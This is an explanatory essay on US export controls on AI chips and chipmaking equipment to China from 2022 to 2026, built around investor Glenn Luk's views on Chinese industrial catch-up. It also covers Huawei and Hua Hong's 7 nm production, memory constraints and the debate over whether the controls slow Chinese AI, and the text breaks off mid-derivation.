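# Glenn Luk's views on US semiconductor export controls against China

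## Who Glenn Luk is and what the US controls restrict

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted the sale to China of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the machines that make them. The US government says the restrictions are meant to preserve the American lead in chips and AI, slow the growth of a rival Chinese chip industry, and keep the technology from the Chinese military. Glenn Luk, an American investor and company founder, comments on China's economy and technology. His commentary bears on whether China can make the restricted chips and machines itself, whether the restrictions speed up that process, and whether they meanwhile hold back Chinese AI.

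Export controls ban the sale of listed goods, software and services abroad, or require a licence for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on chips.

### Luk's career and public record

Luk described his career at length in *Glenn Luk*, a ninety-minute interview with the physicist Steve Hsu on the Manifold podcast on 18 April 2024. He grew up in New Jersey, in a family with ties to Taiwan, Hong Kong and mainland China, and studied finance and computer science. He had planned to go to Silicon Valley, but because of the dot-com crash he went to Deutsche Bank in Hong Kong. He spent three years there in the early 2000s, working on mergers and acquisitions, mostly for state-owned oil, gas and power companies.

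In 2004 he moved to New York and joined the technology group of Investcorp, a private equity firm based in Bahrain. He started with semiconductors and telecom equipment and moved on to business software, digital marketing and security. He recalled that by 2005 or 2006, Huawei, then a little-known Chinese maker of telecom equipment, was already coming up in meetings about a Texas software company the group had invested in. He left Investcorp after close to a decade, and in 2014 he started a business with friends to help Americans understand and buy health insurance. Since then he has mostly invested in and worked with young companies.

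Luk studied chip companies as an investor about twenty years ago, as part of one job. That experience is relevant, but it doesn't give him inside knowledge of Chinese chip factories today.

Luk's method may matter more than his time in the industry. He told Hsu that national totals such as GDP explain little about a country of 1.4 billion people, and that an analyst has to pick one industry and read its accounts. He gave the example of high-speed rail. He had doubted that the network could cover its costs, but changed his mind after working through the state railway company's Chinese-language financial statements, which it publishes because it sells bonds. He sees official Chinese statistics as the imperfect work of "bean counters", not as wholesale fabrication. His method is harder to apply to advanced chips, because investors would most like to see the yield, the share of chips on a wafer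 that work, and chipmakers rarely disclose it for their newest processes.

Luk publishes short posts on X and a Substack newsletter at readwriteinvest.com, and he appears as a guest on podcasts. The interviews are long, but they cover the whole Chinese economy. He has written few formal essays, and the one Hsu links to in the notes to the interview is about railways. In the interview, Luk mentions chips only once, in passing. After naming telecom equipment, solar power and electric cars as industries in which Chinese firms caught up, he adds that "it's potentially happening with chips". The export controls never come up, although the first of them were eighteen months old by then.

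*Discussion with Glenn Luk on China's investment priorities over past 30 years* (TP Huang, 2026) summarises a 97-minute conversation from February 2026 about what China has invested in since the reform era began. The summary ends with the pursuit of energy and technological independence and does not mention chips. Readers therefore have to infer Luk's position on the controls from a few short, dated remarks. His general account of how Chinese industries develop is useful context for those remarks, but someone could accept all of it and still support the controls.

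### Making an AI chip

An AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of simple calculations at once, with fast memory mounted beside it. Data centres link thousands of these chips to supply compute, the computing power available to train and run AI models. Making the chips takes several steps, and the US restricts something at almost every step.

1. Design. Engineers lay out the circuit with specialised software, much of it American. Huawei designs its own AI chips, the Ascend line, which is the main Chinese alternative to those of the American company Nvidia. US policy on the software has wavered. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), BIS told the software firms in 2025 that they needed licences for Chinese sales, then dropped the demand in July after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets.

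2. Lithography. A factory coats a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive layer, and a machine prints the circuit pattern onto it with light. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines are the older kind. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a much shorter wavelength and print finer lines; only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and it sells none to China. A factory without EUV can still print fine patterns by exposing one layer several times with DUV, at a cost in time and usually in yield. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, produced the processor of a 2023 Huawei phone this way, as Dick James, in *China’s SMIC Plays 7 nm Card*, explained. (The "7 nm" is the name of a manufacturing generation and does not measure any part of the chip. Smaller numbers mean newer, denser generations.) The US restricts both the more advanced DUV machines and this multiple-exposure technique.

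3. Deposition, etching and inspection. Other machines lay down thin films of material, cut away the parts that the printed pattern leaves exposed, and look for defects. The factory repeats the cycle of printing, depositing and etching many times to build up the chip. These machines and the lithography tools together make up what the industry calls chipmaking equipment, and the US restricts their sale for advanced production.

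4. Memory. A fast processor is of little use if it has to wait for data. AI chips therefore need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another. Memory companies make it in separate factories. The US has restricted its sale to China since December 2024.

5. Packaging. Here a factory joins the processor and the memory stacks in one unit with very dense wiring. The US restricts the equipment for the most advanced versions of this work. Packaging also offers a way round the other limits, since a manufacturer can group several older chips to do some of the work of one newer chip.

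The US also restricts finished chips and, since November 2026, has restricted renting large amounts of computing time on them. To do without imports altogether, China has to replace foreign chips, tools and materials with Chinese-made ones at each of these steps, a process called domestic substitution.

The controls also leave much unrestricted. In September 2025 the Congressional Research Service listed older-generation production technology, materials, open-source technology and training for Chinese staff among the things Chinese firms could still get. Direct US sales of chipmaking equipment to China were still $4.2 billion in 2024, down from $6.8 billion in 2021. These figures exclude whatever American firms sold through third countries.

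### The controls from 2022 to 2026

Before 2022 the US mostly targeted particular companies. The first Trump administration put Huawei and SMIC on the Entity List, so exporters needed a licence to sell them controlled goods. The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods that foreign firms make with American technology, and in 2020 BIS widened it to cover foreign factories making chips for Huawei. Sales to both companies could still continue under licence. The Congressional Research Service notes that BIS reportedly licensed more than $100 billion of exports to them between November 2020 and April 2021.

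The rules of 7 October 2022 applied to China as a whole. BIS required licences for the strongest AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and for the equipment to make advanced chips. The official aim was to limit China's access to advanced computing and its ability to produce the chips itself. According to the policy journal American Affairs, the thresholds for factories were 16 or 14 nm for processors, 18 nm for working memory (DRAM) and 128 layers for storage memory (NAND). BIS also restricted what American citizens and residents could do for such factories, and the US toolmakers Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research had to pull their American staff out of them. The US acted alone at first, then negotiated similar limits with Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies make other essential tools.

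Nvidia adapted within weeks. It sold China the A800 and H800, versions of the restricted chips with slower connections between chips (400 gigabytes a second, down from 600). The Chinese company DeepSeek later used the H800 for its AI model.

In October 2023 BIS revised its rules with the stated purpose of closing that gap. It began to judge chips by their total processing performance and their performance per unit of area, so a slower connection no longer got a chip under the limit. Nvidia then produced the H20, a cut-down H100 with fewer processing cores but strong memory. That made it weaker for training new models but quite good at inference, which means running existing models.

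The next large step came in December 2024, when BIS restricted sales of advanced HBM to all of China, along with more chipmaking equipment, and extended the foreign direct product rule to match. Until then, including when Luk spoke to Hsu that April, Chinese firms could still buy HBM in bulk. Officially, the aim was to hinder China's production of advanced chips with military uses. *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the goal more bluntly as degrading China's AI industry, with Huawei's Ascend chips as the key target. BIS also added 140 companies to the Entity List. Most of them belonged to China's own equipment industry, according to The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024). The list left out CXMT, China's leading memory chipmaker and its best hope of making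 HBM at home, which is strange if the purpose was to deny China HBM.

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued its last major measure, the AI Diffusion Rule. It sorted countries into three tiers for buying advanced chips, to stop China from getting compute through third countries. The second Trump administration cancelled it that May.

Meanwhile, DeepSeek had released R1, a reasoning model that competed with the best American ones. Rhodium Group writes that, for some observers, this discredited the premise that limiting chips could secure a lasting US lead. Others concluded that the controls should also cover the H20. In April 2025 the US government required a licence for the H20 (May in the Congressional Research Service's timeline). Nvidia told investors that the government was concerned the chip might be used in a Chinese supercomputer.

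The restriction lasted about three months. In July the administration said it would license the H20, and in August it did so on condition that the government receive 15% of the proceeds. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick both tied the approval to trade talks over rare earths, as Geopolitechs' *China’s Mixed Reactions to the H20 Ban Lift* recounts. This explanation had little to do with supercomputers. China's cyberspace regulator raised security concerns about the H20, and in September it effectively blacklisted another chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market.

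From January 2026 the administration went further and licensed sales of the H200, a far stronger chip than the H20, although analysts who spoke to Fortune (2025) in August had taken the H20 deal for a one-off product of the trade negotiations. Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* ranks the H200 as Nvidia's second most powerful chip and notes that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the White House AI adviser David Sacks had campaigned for the change. President Trump, who had announced it in December 2025, said it would support American jobs and manufacturing.

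The latest rule further restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced chips outside China. A ban on shipping a chip to Shanghai does not stop a Shanghai company from renting the same chip in Malaysia over the internet. The Diffusion Rule would have limited such arrangements, but after its cancellation Chinese companies could keep renting chips this way for another eighteen months. BIS (2026) announced the new rule on 15 November 2026, saying it aimed to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions. The rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for advanced chips in any data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires licences for shipments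 of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on, with an exception for many American-owned operations.

Unusually, BIS stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Alina Maria Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen this before. On 17 November, CNA's *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'* (2026) reported that China had condemned the new curbs and promised "necessary measures" in return.

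## Can China replace the chips and tools it is denied?

China has replaced some of what the controls deny it, but it has got further with chips than with the machines that make them. SMIC has supplied 7 nm processors for Huawei phones since 2023, and a second Chinese manufacturer was preparing its own 7 nm line in 2026. But SMIC still prints its chips on Dutch machines, and Huawei's output of AI chips remains small. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (June 2026) puts that output at a fraction of what the US-led industry makes.

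Luk has said little about why chips should follow the pattern of other Chinese industries, so his argument that China can catch up is based mostly on his general account of how those industries developed.

### How Luk explains China's industrial catch-up

In Luk's view, Chinese companies learned by copying, because engineers who reverse-engineer a product pick up skills they can use on the next one. He told Hsu that Americans had long assumed these companies could only copy. His main example is Huawei, which over about fifteen years went from being late to 3G mobile networks to roughly catching up with 4G and taking the lead with 5G. Luk calls manufacturing a "mentor apprentice business". He says American companies taught Chinese factory owners, who taught their workers, while the United States stopped training a next generation of its own.

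He also points to education. By his figures, 10 to 11 million people now enter the Chinese workforce each year from colleges and vocational schools. People in the largest generation, born around 1985, mostly never went to college. They worked in the export factories and then built the housing and railways. Today's graduates go to companies such as the carmaker BYD, which hires tens of thousands of them. Huang's introduction to the February 2026 conversation describes the same sequence, from export factories to property and infrastructure and then to high technology.

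In Luk's account, scale also turns scarcity into ample supply over time. He recalls that in the early 2000s China could not build power stations fast enough and found imported power equipment expensive. High-speed rail later grew large enough to support its own specialised machinery, including automated equipment that travels along the line and checks the track. He said that other industries had developed special equipment in the same way. This takes time. Luk expected China to need five times its electric-car capacity over fifteen years, and he stressed that people, skills and a whole supply chain have to be in place first.

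Luk has applied only parts of this to chips. In 2024 he raised the possibility that China could catch up, and in 2026 he pointed to Chinese toolmakers and the second 7 nm factory. He has made no traceable argument that graduates or a large home market will make up for the lack of EUV lithography.

Luk's own remark about apprenticeship also reveals a weakness in the analogy. Chinese telecoms companies learned while trade was open, but in chips some of the mentors left when American toolmakers withdrew their staff in October 2022. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls at the White House and the State Department, discusses how AI chips differ from other industries that China has localized. One obvious difference is that China cannot buy EUV machines. Another is that the most advanced chips keep improving. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC now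 makes 2 nm chips, which heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* counts as three full generations ahead of 7 nm.

China may not have to follow the same path, however. He Pengyu, a former student of the economist Lu Feng, argues that older kinds of chips can drive innovation too. The newsletter that presents his commentary compares this with cars, where Chinese firms never matched their rivals' combustion engines but got round the problem with batteries and electric motors. The equivalents in chips would be open-source processor designs, older DUV machines and advanced packaging. This is He's argument, not Luk's. It is plausible for many products, but less so for AI data centres, where a buyer who uses weaker chips needs more of them, along with more memory and electricity.

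### From phone processors to AI processors

In 2023, Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone provided the first strong evidence that China could replace chips it was denied. Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon designed the phone's main processor, which had a built-in 5G modem, and SMIC manufactured the chip. CSIS saw the phone as Huawei's return to a business that years of US controls had effectively closed to it.

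SMIC went on to make a series of chips, although many experts had thought the phone might be a one-off because Huawei and its suppliers would struggle to make such chips at scale. Fortune (2024) reported that the consultancy TechInsights took apart Huawei's next phone, the Pura 70, and concluded with "high confidence" that its newer processor came from SMIC's 7 nm line.

A phone processor is a much easier product than an AI processor, though, mainly because it is smaller. Suppose that defects land on a wafer at random. The chance that a chip escapes all of them is then roughly

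yield = e^(−D × A),

where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the chip. If a phone processor of 100 square millimetres has a yield of 80%, an AI processor of 650 square millimetres on the same line has a yield of 0.8 to the power of 6.5, or about 23%. (These numbers are illustrative, and manufacturers can do better by switching off a faulty part of a chip and selling the rest.) A factory can therefore run a decent phone business on a process that wastes most of its large chips.

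The early Ascend chips are also weaker evidence of China's chipmaking ability than they looked. Shen's *TSMC chips in Huawei AI accelerator cast doubt on SMIC's capabilities* reported in October 2024 that TechInsights had found a 7 nm chip made by TSMC inside one of Huawei's AI products. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, had written that Huawei got around TSMC's checks on its customers. Huawei can store processors bought this way and use them in products long afterwards, so sales of Ascend chips overstate what Chinese factories can make until the stock runs out. Measuring substitution therefore requires counting new wafers from Chinese production lines.

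### Hua Hong and the second 7 nm factory

In 2026, Luk posted about the 7 nm process at Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker. He stressed the role of domestic toolmakers, including SiCarrier, and the fact that a second Chinese factory had reached that level.

The report behind the post, Reuters' *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive* (16 March 2026), relied on unnamed sources. Hua Hong's subsidiary Huali was preparing a 7 nm process at a Shanghai plant that had previously made 22 and 28 nm chips. Research had begun in 2025 in collaboration with Huawei. Biren, a Chinese AI chip designer that lost access to TSMC after the US blacklisted it in 2023, was already using the line for prototypes. Two of the sources said Huali planned an initial capacity of a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026 and more later. Shares in Hua Hong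 Semiconductor, the sister company that plans to take control of Huali, rose 12% that day, according to Reuters.

Luk's second point holds up well. Until then SMIC had been the only Chinese company able to make 7 nm chips, so any fault or accident at SMIC, or any new sanction against it, threatened the whole domestic supply. A second producer also gives designers such as Biren an alternative if Huawei takes up most of SMIC's capacity.

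The point about toolmakers is harder to assess. Reuters reported that domestic suppliers, including SiCarrier, had supported the research, and that SiCarrier had tested its equipment at a site in Shenzhen. But Reuters could not determine which companies supplied the main equipment, or how efficient the line was. heise online considers it plausible that Hua Hong is adopting SMIC's process, which SMIC runs on ASML's immersion machines, the more advanced kind of DUV tool. If Hua Hong does the same, the new line shows that Chinese firms can transfer a process from one factory to another, but it is much weaker evidence that they can replace ASML's lithography machines.

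### What a few thousand wafers would yield

A rough calculation shows what the plan could mean for AI. The "few thousand wafers" figure comes from Reuters, and all the other numbers are round assumptions.

Take 3,000 wafers a month. A standard wafer is 300 millimetres across and has room for about 80 processors of 650 square millimetres, once the space lost at the edge is subtracted. That gives 240,000 possible processors a month. Suppose too that each finished AI chip joins two processors and eight stacks of HBM, and that Chinese buyers can get 200,000 stacks a month for this line. Finished output is then the smaller of two numbers:

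- working processors divided by two
- memory stacks divided by eight

| Yield | Working processors a month | AI chips the processors allow | AI chips the memory allows | Finished AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 48,000 | 24,000 | 25,000 | 24,000 |
| 40% | 96,000 | 48,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| 60% | 144,000 | 72,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 |

At a yield of 20%, the number of working processors limits output. Tripling the yield would triple that number but add only 1,000 finished chips a month, because there would not be enough memory for the rest. With twice the memory, the same improvement would raise output from 24,000 to 50,000 a month.

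The result depends heavily on all of these guesses. "A few thousand" could as easily mean 2,000 or 5,000, and Huali may well use part of the line for other products. The wafer figure is also a target, and new lines often take a long time to reach theirs. Still, I think such a line could plausibly make tens of thousands of AI chips a month at best, which would help China but fall far short of making it independent.

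### Memory and machines

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a constraint. Chinese companies could stock up on foreign HBM before the December 2024 restrictions, but now they need a domestic source, most likely CXMT. In April 2025, ChinaTalk estimated that CXMT was three to four years behind in HBM. Luk's account gives some reason to expect that gap to shrink, since CXMT already makes ordinary memory in bulk and can learn from it. But stacking memory takes different skills from making processors, and a second 7 nm factory would not provide them.

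Huawei's efforts are evidence both that China is learning to make chipmaking equipment and that it still depends on foreign tools. SemiAnalysis describes SiCarrier as a company that Huawei created to copy foreign tools, and reports that it raised $2.8 billion. Huawei has also bought more than $9 billion of tools, partly to equip its own factories and partly to take apart and replicate. Copying tools in this way closely resembles the process Luk described to Hsu, in which copying builds skills. The purchases also mean that Huawei's expansion has so far relied on imported machines. In 2024, SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei's network of factories would spend $7.3 billion on foreign tools, more than half of them American.

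SemiAnalysis also relayed reports that Huawei's factories could out-produce SMIC within a year. In March 2026, Reuters still named SMIC as the only Chinese company capable of 7 nm production, so Huawei's factories had not yet overtaken it, at least at that level.

Even with perfect data, Chinese toolmakers' share of domestic demand would be a poor measure of independence, because a factory could buy nine-tenths of its equipment from them and still stop if it could not get or repair its lithography machines. A better measure is whether a Chinese version of each type of machine runs in daily production at an acceptable yield. For lithography at 7 nm, public evidence suggests that China still relies on ASML's machines. The American Enterprise Institute says that SMIC and Huawei are acquiring and repurposing older immersion machines, which it considers a critical gap in the controls.

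China also depends heavily on imported chips more broadly. McGuire (2025) told a House subcommittee that China imported $385 billion of chips in 2024. SMIC and Hua Hong had combined revenue of about $13.8 billion in 2025, according to heise online. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a contract chipmaker earns only part of a chip's final price and many imported chips leave China again inside phones and laptops. Even so, the gap is so large that replacing imports in general, rather than a few strategic products, would probably take many years.

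### Did the controls cause the substitution?

Critics argue that the controls created customers for Chinese suppliers. Before the restrictions, even Huawei preferred to buy high-end chips from established foreign companies, and factory managers had little reason to risk a production line on an untested Chinese machine. Chinese toolmakers therefore lacked practice in real factories, which was what they most needed. Once foreign tools were cut off, or could be at any moment, managers had to give domestic suppliers a chance. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* says the Biden-era controls "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance.

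This argument fits well with Luk's emphasis on learning by doing, but his examples do not prove it. China caught up in solar power and electric cars without a comparable American embargo on the machines, and Luk told Hsu that much of the progress came from Chinese companies' own hard work. One could therefore conclude that China would have caught up in chips anyway.

Supporters of the controls make much the same point. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* notes that China had an official policy of reducing its dependence on foreign chips and chipmaking equipment before April 2018, when the US restricted chip sales to the Chinese telecom company ZTE. The goal was already in the technical roadmap for Made in China 2025, Beijing's plan for advanced manufacturing. On this view, the controls did not create the goal, and selling China more tools would only have helped China reach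 it.

Some supporters go further and blame weak enforcement for China's progress. Fuller (2023), in *Tech War or Phony War?*, found that US licensing of chipmaking equipment had been surprisingly loose since October 2022. He wrote that China had made little progress in replacing the critical foreign machines, and he linked SMIC's success with the Mate 60 Pro chip to the loose licensing. Testimony from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours tighter controls, likewise says that gaps in the equipment rules "meaningfully enabled" China's advance. If they are right, the Mate 60 Pro is poor evidence that denying China technology leads it to develop substitutes, because China had not really been denied the tools.

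The reply about Beijing's policy is correct, but Chinese companies kept buying foreign chips for years while Beijing wanted domestic ones. The controls did not change Beijing's goal, but they plausibly changed what companies bought and so sped up substitution. They also hindered substitution because, according to American Affairs, the October 2022 package restricted inputs to Chinese toolmakers. The same rules that brought those toolmakers customers made their machines harder to build.

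US controls are no longer the only thing protecting demand for Chinese chips. Beijing barred the country's major technology companies from buying Nvidia chips, which *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* interprets as a sign that Chinese chips had become good enough to allow a break from Nvidia. A government might equally impose a ban because its companies would otherwise keep choosing the foreign product. After Washington agreed to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, a Commerce Department official told Congress on 24 February 2026 that the company had yet to sell one to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). PC Gamer, citing Reuters and the Wall Street Journal, reported that Chinese authorities had approved imports of the chip, so a permanent Chinese refusal alone cannot explain the lack of sales.

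Purchase data would be the best evidence of whether the controls or Beijing's own policy drove substitution. If the controls did, Chinese suppliers should have gained share fastest in the equipment the US restricted, and their gains should have accelerated soon after each new rule. If Beijing's policy did, their share should have risen at a similar pace in unrestricted equipment, starting before 2018. The comparison would be imperfect because a company that fears the next round of controls may drop an American supplier whose products are still legal.

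A second test would be to relax the rules. If both governments let Chinese companies buy chips freely and many of those companies returned to Nvidia, that would suggest that restrictions had been sustaining demand for Huawei's Ascend chips. The restrictions could still have helped Huawei, which would keep whatever it had learned in the meantime.

Neither test is easy to run from outside China. American Affairs warns that political sensitivity has made it harder to follow the progress of Huawei, the toolmakers and the smaller suppliers of gases and materials. Companies that succeed in replacing American equipment have reason to keep quiet, since publicity could bring new sanctions. Public evidence may therefore understate how far substitution has gone, although announcements meant for investors or officials in Beijing may exaggerate it.

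## Do the controls slow Chinese AI? Luk and the supporters of the controls

The controls have probably slowed Chinese AI somewhat, mainly by leaving Chinese companies short of compute. Chinese labs still release models that are within months of the best American ones. Luk has said very little about this.

### What Luk has said about Chinese AI

Luk's most direct comment on Chinese AI is a thread on X about DeepSeek. He rejected a SemiAnalysis report that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model. He also said that Nvidia lacked the number format DeepSeek had adopted. A model contains billions of numbers, and storing each in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the memory they need. Formats such as MXFP8 limit the loss of precision by giving each small block of numbers a shared scale factor, and DeepSeek's format works in much the same way.

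Luk seems only partly right on this last point. A reader of the newsletter Interconnect pointed out in a comment that Nvidia's Blackwell chips already support MXFP8. Luk's claim better fits the older generation, which includes the H800 and H20.

Luk has made no traceable statement on the H20 or H200 sales, or on how far Chinese models lag, so only his remarks on manufacturing are relevant here. If he is right that China may be catching up in chips, Chinese labs will have more domestic compute each year and may eventually do without Nvidia. However, the labs are competing now. China could match today's best Nvidia chip in 2032, for example, which would support Luk's general account of Chinese industry, but its AI companies could still have been short of chips until then.

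### The supporters' case

The supporters' first premise is that compute largely decides who leads in AI. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, argued this in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). Models improve fairly predictably as developers put more compute into training them. Researchers also keep finding ways to get the same result with less compute, but companies use the savings to train better models, so efficiency doesn't reduce their demand for chips. Amodei expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.

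ChinaTalk argues that the US should concentrate on chips because, of the three ingredients of AI (data, algorithms and hardware), hardware offers democracies the best chance of a long-term advantage. This is plausible, since lithography machines can't spread through published papers or job changes the way algorithms can.

The next premise is that China cannot make enough chips itself. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said China is "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking. McGuire disputed this on ChinaTalk and estimated the size of China's compute shortfall.

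Finally, supporters hold that a lead in AI matters for security. Amodei worried that if China also had millions of chips, it could direct more of its talent and money to military uses of AI. If China lacked those chips, he thought the US and its allies might gain a lasting lead, because AI systems can help build better ones. IFP, a Washington think tank, calls Chinese development of frontier AI on cutting-edge chips an avoidable security risk. The premise that a lead matters for security is the hardest to test. A lead of several months could be decisive if AI quickly transforms weapons and research, but it would matter much less if armies and companies take a decade to put new models to use.

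Supporters also disagree about how well the controls have worked. Gregory Allen, a former CSIS adviser, argued in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* that controls can at best slow and disrupt China's efforts. ChinaTalk praised the October 2022 rules as "prescient" but concluded that the controls were failing to slow China's progress in making advanced chips. McGuire (2025), in *Protecting the Foundation*, was more positive about the limits on chipmaking equipment, which he thought had slowed China but left gaps. He wanted them to cover the whole country instead of particular companies and factories.

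After the H20 deal of August 2025, Schneider (2025) discussed in *EMERGENCY POD* with Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND and the historian Chris Miller why selling memory and chipmaking equipment might matter even more than selling Nvidia chips. A buyer of chipmaking equipment can use it to make chips for years, rather than receiving a fixed number of them.

### The critics' case

Critics answer that scarcity makes engineers more efficient. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be accelerating Chinese AI because Chinese engineers were finding ways to do more with limited compute. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* says that the chip shortage likely encouraged many of the techniques that Chinese companies have since shared openly. SemiAnalysis gives two examples of adapting to the shortage: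 processing many users' requests together, and splitting the stages of answering a request between different machines.

The effect is probably real, but it supports the critics' case less than they suggest, because American labs can read the same papers. If a published technique doubles what every chip can do, a lab with 100,000 chips gains ten times as much as a lab with 10,000. Scarcity would help China overall only if its engineers found efficiency gains large enough to make up for the missing chips and rivals were slow to copy them.

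Jensen Huang is the best-known advocate of a different argument, that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on American technology. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and moving to Huawei's equivalent, CANN, takes a lot of work. According to daily.dev's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang warns DeepSeek running on Huawei chips*, he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that it would be "a horrible outcome" for the United States if DeepSeek optimised its models for Huawei's chips. DeepSeek was then preparing to launch its V4 model on those chips.

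Huang has an obvious interest in selling chips, just as Amodei has one in keeping them from competitors. Still, the argument is serious. Once a major developer has done the work of moving to CANN, others can follow with less effort, and relaxing the controls won't undo that. But dependence on American chips gives Washington leverage only if it is willing to cut off supply, and in the meantime Chinese developers use the chips they buy to train models.

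Luk shares part of the critics' outlook. He emphasises learning by doing, and he told Hsu that Americans have been "constantly surprised" by how quickly China develops. He also said that China has too many people for its resources and so has to do things differently. This resembles the argument about scarcity, but his examples were private cars and houses with lawns. He has not argued on the record that the controls speed up Chinese AI, that Nvidia's sales keep China dependent, or that the US should lift the controls. He is more an observer of Chinese industry than a participant in the policy debate.

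### What DeepSeek's models show

DeepSeek became the critics' main example because it reported in December 2024 that it had trained V3, a model at about the level of OpenAI's GPT-4, for $5.6 million. Its technical report calculated this figure by multiplying about 2.8 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* points out that this leaves out what the company spent on buying chips and other infrastructure. DeepSeek had bought 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the US restricted them. The $5.6 million is therefore roughly what it would cost to rent the chips for the final training run, and a newcomer would need far more to build a company that could do the same.

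V3 is also weak evidence of how China would do without American chips, because DeepSeek trained it on Nvidia's H800s. IFP blames DeepSeek's access to these chips on the delay in restricting them, though it adds that the supercomputer DeepSeek built with them probably broke a separate rule on very large systems. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary first published by The Wire China, treats the model as a reason for smarter controls, since DeepSeek had benefited from gaps in the existing ones.

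Tech Policy Press reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said the company's problem is the ban on advanced chips and has never been money. It would be odd for him to say this if efficiency had made the chips unimportant, though a founder might exaggerate his difficulties. Allen told Congress that the claim that the controls had failed to restrain Chinese AI had some merit. He rejected the further claim that high-performance AI doesn't need huge numbers of advanced chips.

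V4, from April 2026, is a better test because it runs on Huawei's chips. TechInsights (2026) put it at the level of OpenAI's GPT-5. AI Proem's *Part 2* considers V4 strong evidence for Huawei's chips in inference, but warns against concluding that China can now train frontier models entirely on its own chips. It also says V4 makes Jensen Huang's case against the controls look more rational, because DeepSeek's work gives other developers a reason to improve CANN.

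Huawei does better in inference for a technical reason. Training takes an enormous amount of calculation, but when a model answers a user, the chip often spends more of its time waiting for data to arrive from memory, so slow calculation matters less. Huawei also links 384 Ascend processors into one system, while Nvidia's comparable rack links 72. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* calculates that 16,000 Ascend chips would make about 42 such systems and draw around 23 megawatts.

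### How much compute Huawei can supply

The research group Epoch AI has made the most detailed estimate for 2026. It calculates how many Ascend chips Huawei can make from each supply of memory, because memory is the limit on production this year.

| Ascend chip | Source of memory | Estimated units, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Lower-bandwidth memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
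| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

That makes 1.5 million chips, about a third of which rely on foreign memory. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile this year.

To compare this with Nvidia's output, Epoch AI converts every chip into the number of H100s with the same processing power on paper. Huawei's 1.5 million chips equal 880,000 H100s, or about 0.6 each. Nvidia's 5.9 million equal 23 million, or about 3.9 each. Huawei thus makes a quarter as many chips, each with about 15% of the power, and

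0.25 × 0.15 ≈ 0.04,

or 4% of Nvidia's output. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, the share reaches only 6%.

This estimate is not the ratio of Chinese to American compute, because Nvidia sells to the whole world and Chinese companies also have chips from other Chinese designers, Nvidia chips they bought earlier or smuggled in, and, at least until the November 2026 rule, chips they rented abroad. The estimate also overstates Huawei's usable compute relative to Nvidia's, because Huawei's less mature software leaves more of each chip's power unused. The gap is narrower in memory bandwidth per dollar. Epoch AI finds that Huawei's 950DT and Nvidia's B300 may offer the same amount, assuming prices of $20,000 and $40,000.

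### What a lag of several months means

Chinese models trail by much less than one might expect from these figures. In January 2025 Amodei judged DeepSeek's V3 to be close to American models seven to ten months older. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so if TechInsights is right about V4, DeepSeek took about eight months to match it. These are rough comparisons of single models, and "GPT-5-class" is a loose description. They also rely on public release dates, and labs may have stronger models they haven't released.

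It is tempting to conclude that a country only eight months behind can't be suffering much from the controls. But a large shortage of chips can produce a small lag, because the frontier moves so fast. Suppose that a model's quality depends on effective compute, meaning the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. If the leaders' effective compute grows by a factor g each year, a lab with equally good methods but only a fraction f of their computing power trails by

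lag in years = ln(1/f) / ln(g).

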